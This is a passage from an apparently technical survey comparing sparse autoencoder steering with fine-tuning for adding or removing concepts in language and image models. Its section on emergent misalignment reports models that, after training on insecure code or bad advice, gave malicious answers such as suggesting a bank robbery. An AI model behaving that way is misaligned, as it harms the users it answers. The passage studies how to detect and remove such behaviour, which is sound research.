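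Part of the gain came from the choice of features rather than the new labels. The selected features still steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen restored their original Neuronpedia labels. Removing the filter on output scores made only a modest difference. A feature that closely tracks what people call "baseball" thus seems more likely than average to make the model write about baseball, even though what a feature detects is generally a poor guide to how it steers.

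### Whether this matches LoRA

The claim that SAEs steer about as well as LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because the two methods were scored on different tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their SAE scores on Stack Exchange tags with LoRA's published scores on *AxBench*'s concepts (0.602 and 0.580 for Gemma 2 9B). They did not train LoRA on the tags.

The tags were probably easier than *AxBench*'s concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting scored higher on the tags, and they suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might have scored higher too, since clear concepts such as baseball make for clear training examples. Any such gain would reopen the gap, and only training LoRA on the same tags would show how large it is.

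The researchers also selected concepts in a way that favoured the SAE. They searched all pairings of about 131,000 features with a forum's common tags and kept the pairs that matched best, so the test excluded tags without a good feature. This is reasonable for finding out whether SAE features can steer well. But a developer usually starts with a concept and needs a method that works for it. They can train a LoRA on any concept they have examples of, whereas an SAE may have no suitable feature.

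Even on the selected tags, prompting scored higher than SAE steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can test whether a feature has been labelled correctly. They also tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs but could not do it well.

These results show that some decoder directions work well, and that they can be found by carefully matching features to human labels. This contradicts one reading of *AxBench*, that decoder directions are generally too weak to bring out a concept. For an arbitrary concept, *AxBench* still provides the better estimate of how decoder directions compare with fine-tuning, and LoRA has a large lead in its results.

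### Steering with a model's own neurons

If a decoder direction steers only about as well as its label allows, a developer might ask whether training an SAE is necessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published in November 2026 from work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap steered open models with the output vectors of individual MLP neurons, which needs no extra training.

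A neuron's output vector is the fixed vector along which it writes to the residual stream. Developers can add a multiple of it, just as they would with a decoder direction. But the model itself writes along this vector when it processes text, while a decoder direction is the SAE's estimate of something the model represents.

Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap argue that this is less of a problem if one looks at what a neuron outputs as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which are unrelated, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two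 unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

To find a neuron for a concept, researchers in one study used the passages that most activate each neuron, automated descriptions of the neurons, and a readout of what each neuron's output vector promotes. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neuron. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods.

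This result weakens the case for training an SAE only to obtain steering vectors, because the model already contains many usable ones. It is less informative about fine-tuning, because methods trained on labelled examples in *AxBench* ranged from 0.098 for the linear probe to 0.741 for LoReFT. Matching a trained steering method can therefore mean anything from very weak steering to better results than LoRA. Selecting the neurons also relied on what each one writes, a kind of evidence that *AxBench* did not use when it chose SAE features from examples.

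### Output formats and mathematical reasoning

*AxBench* tests whether a method can make a model bring up a concept where it does not belong, but developers more often fine-tune to get answers in a certain format or to improve reasoning. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared SAE features with difference-in-means vectors on tasks like these. Xie did not include fine-tuning, so the study is evidence only about how decoder directions compare with another source of vectors.

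For the format tests, Xie removed the formatting instruction from each prompt and tried to produce the format in Gemma 2 9B by steering alone. To find candidate features, Xie listed the most active features at the prompt's last token, with and without the instruction, and discarded those on both lists. Some of the discarded features represented programming terms and were highly active whatever the prompt asked for.

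- For answers in JSON, a standard data format, the difference-in-means vector succeeded on 97.56 per cent of prompts and the best SAE feature on 43.9 per cent. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.07 per cent. Another feature with a JSON-related label never worked.
- For answers in lower case, the vector reached 95.56 per cent and the best feature 92.22 per cent. The written instruction reached only 80 per cent.
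- For answers in capitals, the best feature reached 81.61 per cent, the written instruction 70.11 per cent and the vector 65.52 per cent.

The labels were again unreliable. The feature that produced capitals had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements, and the labels of the two best features for lower case had no obvious connection to lower case. A developer searching Neuronpedia for "uppercase" would probably have missed the feature that worked best.

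SAE steering failed when the task was to include a particular word. The most active features were nearly the same with and without the instruction, so none stood out as the one to steer with. Xie suggests that the model does not represent this kind of instruction along any single direction that the SAE has learned. Fine-tuning and prompting don't need such a direction.

For mathematics, Xie used the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Steering at a constant high strength made the 2B model write "Since Since Since", so Xie reduced the strength with each new token:

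$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k}$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the steering strength is 400 at the first token, about 119 at the second, 50 at the third and 3.2 at the ninth, so steering mainly affects how the answer begins.

The table gives the percentage of problems where the correct number appeared anywhere in the answer. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of arithmetic word problems.

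| Method | GSM8K, 2B | SVAMP, 2B | GSM8K, 9B | SVAMP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.76 | 39.70 | 22.37 | 64.70 |
| Difference-in-means | 13.04 | 42.20 | 58.68 | 56.00 |
| SAE feature | 18.88 | 43.50 | 52.16 | 70.80 |
| One added word | 18.43 | 44.20 | 51.55 | 68.30 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.30 | 48.50 | 69.68 | 80.60 |

The SAE feature beat the difference-in-means vector in seven of the eight combinations of model and problem set that Xie tested. The exception was GSM8K in the larger model, where the vector scored 6.5 points higher. Each result comes from a single run, and the measure can count wrong answers as correct, because a model can write the correct number before giving a wrong final answer.

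The SAE's gains look less impressive when compared with the row for one added word. Xie added "Since" to the prompt for the 2B model and "to" for the 9B model. Across the eight combinations, the results ranged from 0.7 points better to 2.5 points worse than steering with the SAE feature, and six differed by less than 0.7 points. The feature seems to have helped mostly by getting the model to start its answer in a way that leads to step-by-step working. Giving the model eight worked examples in the prompt helped much more.

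Trained vectors have done better on similar problems. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors that matched full fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are not directly comparable because the models and starting points differ, but they fit the pattern in *AxBench*, where training the vector for the task accounted for most of the difference.

### How far the scores can be trusted

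A program can check Xie's formats and answers, but *AxBench*'s scores depend on an AI judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers in which the judge failed to recognise a concept. When steered with a feature labelled "cavalry", the model explained that "The horse is ready to eat" means the animal is hungry, and the judge gave 0 for the concept. When steered with a feature labelled "spain", the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge again gave 0.

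Such mistakes lower the scores of SAE steering, but not always by much. Of the four failures that Jørgensen and Hansen published, three also scored zero for fluency or for following the request, so a correct concept rating would have left the overall score at 0. The judge could also be too generous. When the request was for names for a video channel that helps students apply to graduate school, the steered model suggested names for a dinosaur channel, and the judge gave it full marks for following the request.

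Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish undergraduates to find out whether people would judge differently from the AI judge. The students gave somewhat higher ratings on some criteria, but the trial gave no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. The difference between 0.165 and 0.615 is also too large for occasional errors to explain, unless the judge makes them far more often with steered answers. A claim that two methods perform equally well is more sensitive to the judge's mistakes.

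Model size is a greater source of uncertainty. *AxBench* covers only two models, the larger with 9 billion parameters. From the smaller to the larger, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while LoRA's fell from 0.64 to 0.59 and the SAE's stayed at about 0.16. If that continued, steering would fall further behind prompting as models improved. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Claude 3 Sonnet remained coherent under much stronger steering than small models do.

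*AxBench* and the forum-tag experiments also test only whether a method can bring out a concept, not whether it can suppress one. An answer that does not contain the concept gets a score of 0, so a method does well if it makes the model mention weddings in every reply. A developer who wants a model to stop mentioning weddings needs a test that gives higher scores to replies without them.

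## Does it remove a concept as well as fine-tuning does?

Tests of removal have the opposite weakness to *AxBench*. If the concept to remove is weddings, a model that writes nonsense gets a perfect score because it never mentions them, unless the test also checks the rest of the output. Researchers have compared SAE steering with weight-changing methods for removing toxic language, hazardous knowledge, broadly harmful behaviour and objects in images. In several of these tests, steering suppressed the target at least as well as those methods. But it often had to push features well below zero, and in some cases it ruined the text or images.

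### Toxic language

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) steered two models away from toxic text: GPT-2 Small (only about 117 million parameters) and the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Each model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic language, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the next 20 tokens.

To find features, they ran the SAEs on a string of profane and derogatory words, took the ten features that were active on the most tokens, and discarded any whose labels had nothing to do with toxicity. They then compared feature ablation with fixed subtraction, which they call constant steering, and with two conditional versions of it:

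- Per-input steering subtracts the decoder direction at every token, but only in texts where the feature is active somewhere.
- Per-token steering subtracts it only at the tokens where the feature is active.

The amount subtracted ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 times the feature's highest recorded activation. The weight-changing methods included ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA for Gemma) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better response in each pair.

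Ablation lowered average toxicity moderately, by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, and DPO did better in both models. Constant steering lowered toxicity much more. In Gemma, it beat every other method at strengths of 1.5 and above, and toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5. In GPT-2, steering with one feature brought toxicity almost to zero at strengths of 2 and above.

The GPT-2 result is weak evidence, because nearly all of its text was incoherent at steering strengths of 1.5 and above. Goyal and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 250 continuations. Per-input and per-token steering kept GPT-2 more fluent but removed less toxicity. Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as it was without steering, even under constant steering at full strength, so its improvement over DPO and LoRA is more convincing. It is unclear whether Gemma stayed more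 fluent because it is larger or because its SAEs use JumpReLU instead of ReLU.

The comparison may still be biased toward steering. For constant steering, the researchers tried each feature separately and reported the one that reduced toxicity most, but they ran DPO and most of the other methods with default settings. Continuations of 20 tokens also give little idea of how a steered model would behave in a long conversation.

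The researchers also asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and about why slurs are harmful. With per-token steering, it answered much as usual, except that some of the offensive words came out censored or garbled. Steering had suppressed the use of toxic words without removing the model's knowledge of them. This is ideal for toxicity, but not when the developer wants to remove the knowledge itself.

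### Hazardous knowledge

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. A common test uses the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which serve as a proxy for dangerous expertise. The fine-tuning method usually used for comparison is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains the weights of a few layers with a two-term loss. One term distorts the model's activations on hazardous text, and the other preserves them on ordinary text.

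Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, made an early attempt at this with SAE features. They tested only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which excludes lucky guesses.

The first experiment used one biology-related feature in Gemma 2B, a model from the generation before Gemma 2, and one question that the model answered correctly with more than 99 per cent probability. Clamping the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. The correct answer became less probable as the clamped value went from −10 to −15, and at around −20 the model gave more than 99 per cent probability to a wrong answer. That value is nearly twice as far from zero as the feature's highest value on the benchmark's text, which was about 11. The edit also did more than make the model forget the answer,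 since a model without the knowledge should have been unsure.

Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B, at each token where a feature was active. This lowered the score on hazardous questions about as much as RMU did. It damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. They concluded that matching fine-tuning would require either better SAEs or a better way of intervening.

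As a check, the researchers used the same features to decide where to intervene but subtracted the decoder directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge. In the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked as well as the matching ones, which suggests that clamping had merely disrupted the model whenever the subject came up. Fine-tuning may have had a similar effect, since after RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A for 62 per cent of the questions, up from 25 per cent.

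Later work improved the results by changing when the clamping happens. A feature for a hazardous subject can also be active on a few tokens of a harmless text, and clamping it there does needless damage. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore based the decision on the whole input:

1. They selected features that were much more active on hazardous text than on Wikipedia text.
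2. For each input, they computed the share of tokens on which at least one of these features was active.
3. They set a threshold that 95 per cent of the Wikipedia texts stayed below.
4. If an input exceeded the threshold, they clamped all the selected features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise they changed nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the features are active on 15 of a question's 50 tokens, the share is 0.3, so the method clamps the features throughout. If they are active on only 4 of the 50, the share is 0.08, so the method doesn't clamp them.

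The table gives Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the questions that the original model answered correctly in every order. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Gradient ascent is fine-tuning that raises the loss on the unwanted text instead of lowering it.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 99.44 | 99.35 |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.22 | 99.03 |
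| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 |
| Clamping based on the whole input | 29.64 | 99.34 |

For each method, Muhamed and colleagues tried many settings and reported the one with the lowest hazardous score among those that kept at least 99 per cent of the unrelated answers. This strict condition explains why gradient ascent seems to do nothing. Clamping came close to chance level under the same condition and clearly beat fine-tuning. Khoriaty and colleagues reported that their clamping, which also depends on the text, preserved more safe knowledge than RMU or the 2024 method.

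The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not ordinary biology, where the selected features are most likely to be active by mistake. Much of the improvement comes from the threshold, which works as a classifier for the subject of the input. The result is strong evidence that SAE features can detect a hazardous subject, but weaker evidence that subtracting their decoder directions removes the knowledge. A developer with such a classifier could also have the model refuse to answer, but the comparison did not include that option.

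### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can cause behaviour that a developer then wants to remove. When researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow bad training data to bad behaviour in general is called emergent misalignment. In another example, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

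In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried both steering and further fine-tuning as remedies for misalignment. For steering, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

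The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a model to play an unrestricted character. Adding its decoder direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, at steering strengths where no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

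Further fine-tuning nearly eliminated misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. They tested steering and retraining in separate experiments, but steering could hardly have improved on these rates.

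Retraining did not remove all the misbehaviour either. On a wider set of tests, some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code. Training on a different subject had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but had not removed the tendency to write insecure code that caused it.

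Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering experiments on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17 to 35 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions misaligned. They then either subtracted features that cause misalignment or added features that this training had weakened.

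Subtracting a single feature sometimes worked very well. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature labelled "megalomaniacal declarations" brought the misalignment rate close to 1 per cent for all three subjects. But the features that caused the most misalignment when added to the aligned versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 did not reliably reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned versions. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches what causes the misalignment in that model.

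Adding a weakened feature was about as effective. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for models trained on medical advice. The last column is for copies trained on good medical advice from the start.

| Model | Feature added | Bad advice | Bad advice, then steering | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant role claims | 22.92 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safety consent warning | 20.74 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
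| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

Steering brought the rates close to those of models that were never trained on the bad advice. However, these are some of the best results from a larger search, and the test had only eight questions, with 30 sampled answers each. Models trained on security advice were harder to repair. The bad training also made the models less coherent, and steering did not fix that. In the security version of Llama, 17.9 per cent of answers were incoherent, compared with 2.1 per cent after training on good advice. Vetter and colleagues did not test whether a little further training on good examples would repair the open models as quickly as it repaired GPT-4o.

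### How steering works in an image generator

Most image generators in this research are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each denoising step, often over 50 steps, until a picture remains. At each step, a network called a U-Net estimates the noise. The U-Net represents the picture as a grid of patches with one activation vector per patch, and its attention layers bring in information from the text prompt.

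A developer who wants to remove horses from the pictures can therefore choose where in the image to intervene, and also at which denoising steps. A common form of the operation is

$$x'_{p,t} = x_{p,t} - \alpha\,M_{p,t}\,d_i$$

where $x_{p,t}$ is the activation for patch $p$ at step $t$. The mask $M_{p,t}$ is 1 if the horse feature is more active on that patch than its average and 0 otherwise, so the subtraction applies only where the SAE detects a horse.

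### Locating an object and subtracting it

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, separated the SAE's two jobs, finding the object and removing it. They ran each of four existing SAE methods in two ways. In one version, they steered as the original method prescribes. In the other, they used the SAE only to find the patches with the object, and replaced the activations there with activations copied from random patches of the same image where the SAE had not found the object. The copied activations come from the model itself, so they stay within its normal range.

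Steering often left visible artifacts, such as grey blobs, in the images. An AI model used as a judge detected them in 43 to 61 per cent of steered images, compared with 8 to 22.5 per cent when the researchers replaced patches instead and 1 to 2 per cent for the unmodified generators. Human judges saw a larger difference between steering and replacing patches. In a sample of 150 images, they found artifacts in 90.7 per cent of those steered with one of the methods and in 10 per cent of those with replaced patches.

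The likely cause is that steering moves activations far outside their usual range. At a typical strength, 19 to 84 per cent of the steered values fell outside the original distribution, depending on the method. Some steered activations were about ten times as long as normal ones.

Two of the four methods scale the features and then replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which adds reconstruction error to every patch. The other two subtract directly from the original activation, as in the formula above. Their artifact rates were still 43 and 61 per cent, so reconstruction error can't be the main problem.

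The table compares some of these methods with methods that change the model's weights, for removing 20 kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. The figures are percentages. An object counts as removed if a classifier fails to recognise it in the picture.

| Method | How it works | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
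| CA | Fine-tuning | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| SalUn | Training of selected weights | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| UCE | Weights computed by formula | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SAeUron | SAE steering | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| SAEmnesia | SAE steering | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| G-SAE | SAE steering | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| G-SAE | Patch replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 |

On these measures, SAE steering is competitive with changing the weights. SAEmnesia removed objects more often than any weight-changing method in the table and did less harm to other content than ESD or UCE. SalUn removed fewer objects but preserved nearly everything else. Unlike ordinary SAEs, SAEmnesia and G-SAE are trained with labels that tie each concept to a particular feature, so they lose the advantage of learning features without labelled data.

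The classifier also can't distinguish a clean picture without a horse from a ruined one, which helps steering in this comparison. Cassano and colleagues counted artifacts for the SAE methods but left those counts out of the comparison with weight-changing methods, so it is unclear whether ESD or SalUn would keep their lead if image quality counted. The best overall result came from patch replacement, which uses the SAE's features for detection but doesn't use the decoder direction.

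Steering also failed with one of the generators, SDXL Turbo, where it removed the object in only 14 per cent of cases and caused artifacts in 61 per cent of images. Patch replacement removed the object no more often, so the SAE had probably missed some of the patches that mattered in this model.

### Subtracting at several places in the network

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, obtained much stronger removal by intervening more widely. They trained one SAE for four blocks of the U-Net in SDXL 1.0 and all 50 denoising steps, then selected ten features for the target concept in each block. Apart from some scaling factors, they changed each block's output as follows:

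$$x' = x - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{10} g_j\,f_j\,d_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's current activation, and the weight $g_j$ falls from 1 for the highest-ranked feature to 0.1 for the tenth. If all the weights were 1, setting $\lambda = 1$ would ablate the features. For nudity they used $\lambda = 5$, which subtracts about five times the top feature's contribution and half of the tenth's. They also capped the total size of the change at each step.

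A detector found nudity or exposed body parts in 59 of 142 images from the original model. After steering, it flagged only one image, for a bare foot. The figures for three methods that edit weights directly were 37, 23 and 16, which Lei and Yao took from an earlier publication. These methods compute new weights by formula instead of training them, so their results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The comparison also does not measure how well each method preserved the rest of the picture.

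Artistic styles were much harder to remove. With 50 features per block instead of 10, styles such as cyberpunk and watercolour became weaker but did not disappear. Lei and Yao attribute this to styles being spread over colour, lighting, texture and composition, which makes it difficult to pick out a compact set of features for each one.

### What weight changes leave behind

Changing the weights does not always remove a concept completely either. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined six methods that erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing its weights. In about a fifth of the cases they tried, the edited model still produced the concept when the prompt asked for it.

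They then took combinations of method and concept where the erasure seemed to work, and tested whether adding SAE decoder directions to the edited model's activations would bring the concept back. It did in 40 of 67 combinations. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28, but styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in only 14 of 39. Random directions of the same size almost never brought a concept back.

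This result shows that the later parts of the edited models could still turn a direction from the original model into a picture of the concept. It does not prove that the edited models still contained the concepts, because the directions themselves supply information about the concept and could make it appear even when the prompt didn't mention it.

The count of 40 is also generous because it includes combinations that passed under either of two rules for choosing where to intervene. When Shi and colleagues fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images for one erased concept, cats, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with 0 of 48 for random directions.

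Five of the six methods had changed only the layers that bring in the text prompt. The sixth, a version of ESD, had changed the other layers instead. Among the object and nudity combinations, the concept did not return in two, and both used this version of ESD. This fits the idea that many weight-changing methods cut the link between a word and a picture without removing the model's ability to draw the picture.

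### Why one direction may not be enough

Subtracting a single decoder direction can leave part of a concept in place because other features represent that part. Feature splitting makes this more likely in large dictionaries. Goyal and colleagues found that steering with the best single feature left Gemma's toxicity 0.062 higher on average with an SAE of about 65,000 features than with one of about 16,000. Subtracting the sum of all the toxicity features' directions reduced this difference to 0.01.

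A concept can also consist of several behaviours with different causes. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. It did state more falsehoods when steered with a feature for sarcasm and satire. No misaligned model behaved exactly like a model steered with just one of the ten features, so removing a single feature would probably not have made any of them fully normal.

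Removing more features creates another problem, because the unwanted concept shares many of them with other concepts. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) measured this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They fine-tuned four small models on facts about invented writers, then tried to make each model forget some of the writers and remember the others. They did this by weakening the 50 to 500 features most specific to a writer, reducing the most specific one to about 2 per cent of its value.

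Their measure of success was how much the loss rose on facts to forget, divided by how much it rose on facts to keep:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. When $S$ is 1, the edit harms both kinds of fact equally. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to about 64,000, $S$ rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0.

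Hatua and colleagues link this to how many features the two kinds of fact share. As the dictionary grew, the overlap among the features most relevant to the edit fell from 90 to 47 per cent in GPT-2 Large but rose to almost 100 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Better reconstruction may also have contributed. Their method replaces each activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and any reconstruction error raises both losses, which pulls $S$ towards 1.

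These results are consistent with the finding about toxicity, because feature splitting is a disadvantage when a developer subtracts one feature but can be an advantage when they subtract hundreds. However, $S$ is a ratio, so it does not measure how much the models forgot, and the study did not include unlearning by fine-tuning.

In images, part of a concept can remain in neighbouring patches. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches where one of their SAEs detected the object, they removed it in 49 per cent of cases. Replacing the adjacent patches as well raised this to 85 per cent. When Lei and Yao erased a green truck, the green spread into the background. After they erased a horse, the model sometimes drew a person with the horse's outline, because the early denoising steps had already fixed the rough layout of the picture.

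Later layers can also put back what the developer has removed. If $d_i$ has length one, the amount of the wedding direction in the final residual stream after an edit at layer $\ell$ is

$$d_i^\top x_{\text{final}} = d_i^\top x' + \sum_{k \ge \ell} d_i^\top o_k(x')$$

where $x'$ is the edited activation and $o_k(x')$ is what layer $k$ adds afterwards. The edit sets the first term directly, but it affects the sum only to the extent that the later layers depend on what the developer changed.

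Suppose a token has 3 units of the wedding direction at the edited layer. The later layers add a third of a unit for each unit they receive, plus 1 unit from other features, such as those for brides and churches. Without steering, the final amount is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Ablating the feature removes the first two terms and leaves 1 unit. To bring the total to zero, the developer must clamp the feature to −0.75, since −0.75 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.

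This may partly explain why clamping to zero had no effect on the biology question while large negative values did, although Farrell and colleagues left the effect on later layers for future work. Lei and Yao found something similar in SDXL, where the activity of a concept's features shifted from the earliest of the four blocks towards the later ones as denoising went on. An edit at the first block alone would therefore miss a growing share of that activity. Subtracting at several layers reduces this problem, and so can fine-tuning if it changes the layers that would otherwise restore the concept.

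## What else changes in the model's behaviour?

Steering a model away from weddings is of little use if the model also gets worse at arithmetic or stops answering the question. *AxBench* measured only two side effects, loss of fluency and failure to address the request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider set of tests, called SteerScope, to compare 23 methods of bringing out a concept in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including SAE steering, LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompting. Any activation steering method that brought out concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere.

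### How SteerScope adds up side effects

Yang and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of *Gemma Scope* features, as *AxBench* had done, and prepared 144 examples for each. They then tested the models on eleven measures of side effects:

- an AI judge's ratings of fluency and of relevance to the request
- scores for general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and following exact instructions
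- scores for truthfulness, two forms of social bias, and two measures of how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones

For a measure $j$ on which higher is better, the damage at steering strength $\alpha$ is

$$D_j(\alpha) = \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

where $x_j$ is the average score and $s_j$ is the length of the scale. The sign is reversed for measures on which lower is better. The overall figure is the plain average of the eleven values, so 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale.

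An average like this can hide a serious loss. A model whose mathematics score fell from 80 to 25 per cent, with no other change, would have an overall figure of only 0.05. To test how much the equal weighting mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, no other method at any strength had both a stronger effect than prompting and fewer side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, this still held in 89 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger.

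A developer who needs a stronger effect than prompting gives might accept the damage caused by A-PSR, a steering method that trains a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength to the activation at each token. On a scale from 0 to 2, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with overall damage of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

Methods that do not train their vector for the task, including SAE steering, generally had worse trade-offs than methods that do. Yang and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the difference, as it seems to in *AxBench*.

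Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. In Gemma 2 2B, adding small amounts of some vectors raised accuracy on the knowledge test, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The effect therefore depended on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model slightly.

### Fine-tuning has side effects too

The table shows changes from the original model on English requests. All three ratings run from 0 to 2. The results for full fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts in the 2B model and 15 in the 9B model, while the other results cover 50.

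| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
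| SAE, labelled feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SAE, feature chosen from examples | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the smaller model, LoRA reduced relevance nearly three times as much as prompting did, and full fine-tuning about six times as much. Some of this loss probably comes from the training examples. Yang and colleagues had a language model write them and told it to include the concept even if that made the answer less coherent. Fine-tuning on better examples might reduce relevance less.

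SAE steering reduced relevance more than LoRA did for each point of concept gained. In the smaller model, relevance fell by 0.12 points per point of concept gained with prompting, 0.28 with LoRA, 0.58 with full fine-tuning and 0.96 with the labelled SAE feature. The total drop with SAE steering was half that with LoRA, but SAE steering also added very little of the concept. In the larger model, the drop per point gained was 1.52 with the SAE and 0.23 with LoRA.

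The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAE steering because Yang and colleagues used one strength for all concepts, while *AxBench* chose a strength for each. The best strength varies between features, so a single value will be too weak for some and destructive for others. Yang and colleagues did not adjust the strength of LoRA or full fine-tuning, although a developer can scale a weight update much like a vector.

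Side effects also grew when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. In the 2B model, the labelled SAE feature brought out its concept about as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.15 to 0.31 and that of fluency from 0.13 to 0.28. LoRA's loss of relevance rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Full fine-tuning lost no more relevance than in English, but its concept gain fell from 1.17 to 0.88. A steering strength that works in English may therefore degrade responses too much in other languages.

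### Forgetting after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can lose abilities unrelated to its training examples, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen because the loss covers only the responses in the training set, so gradient descent can change the model's output on anything else without increasing the loss.

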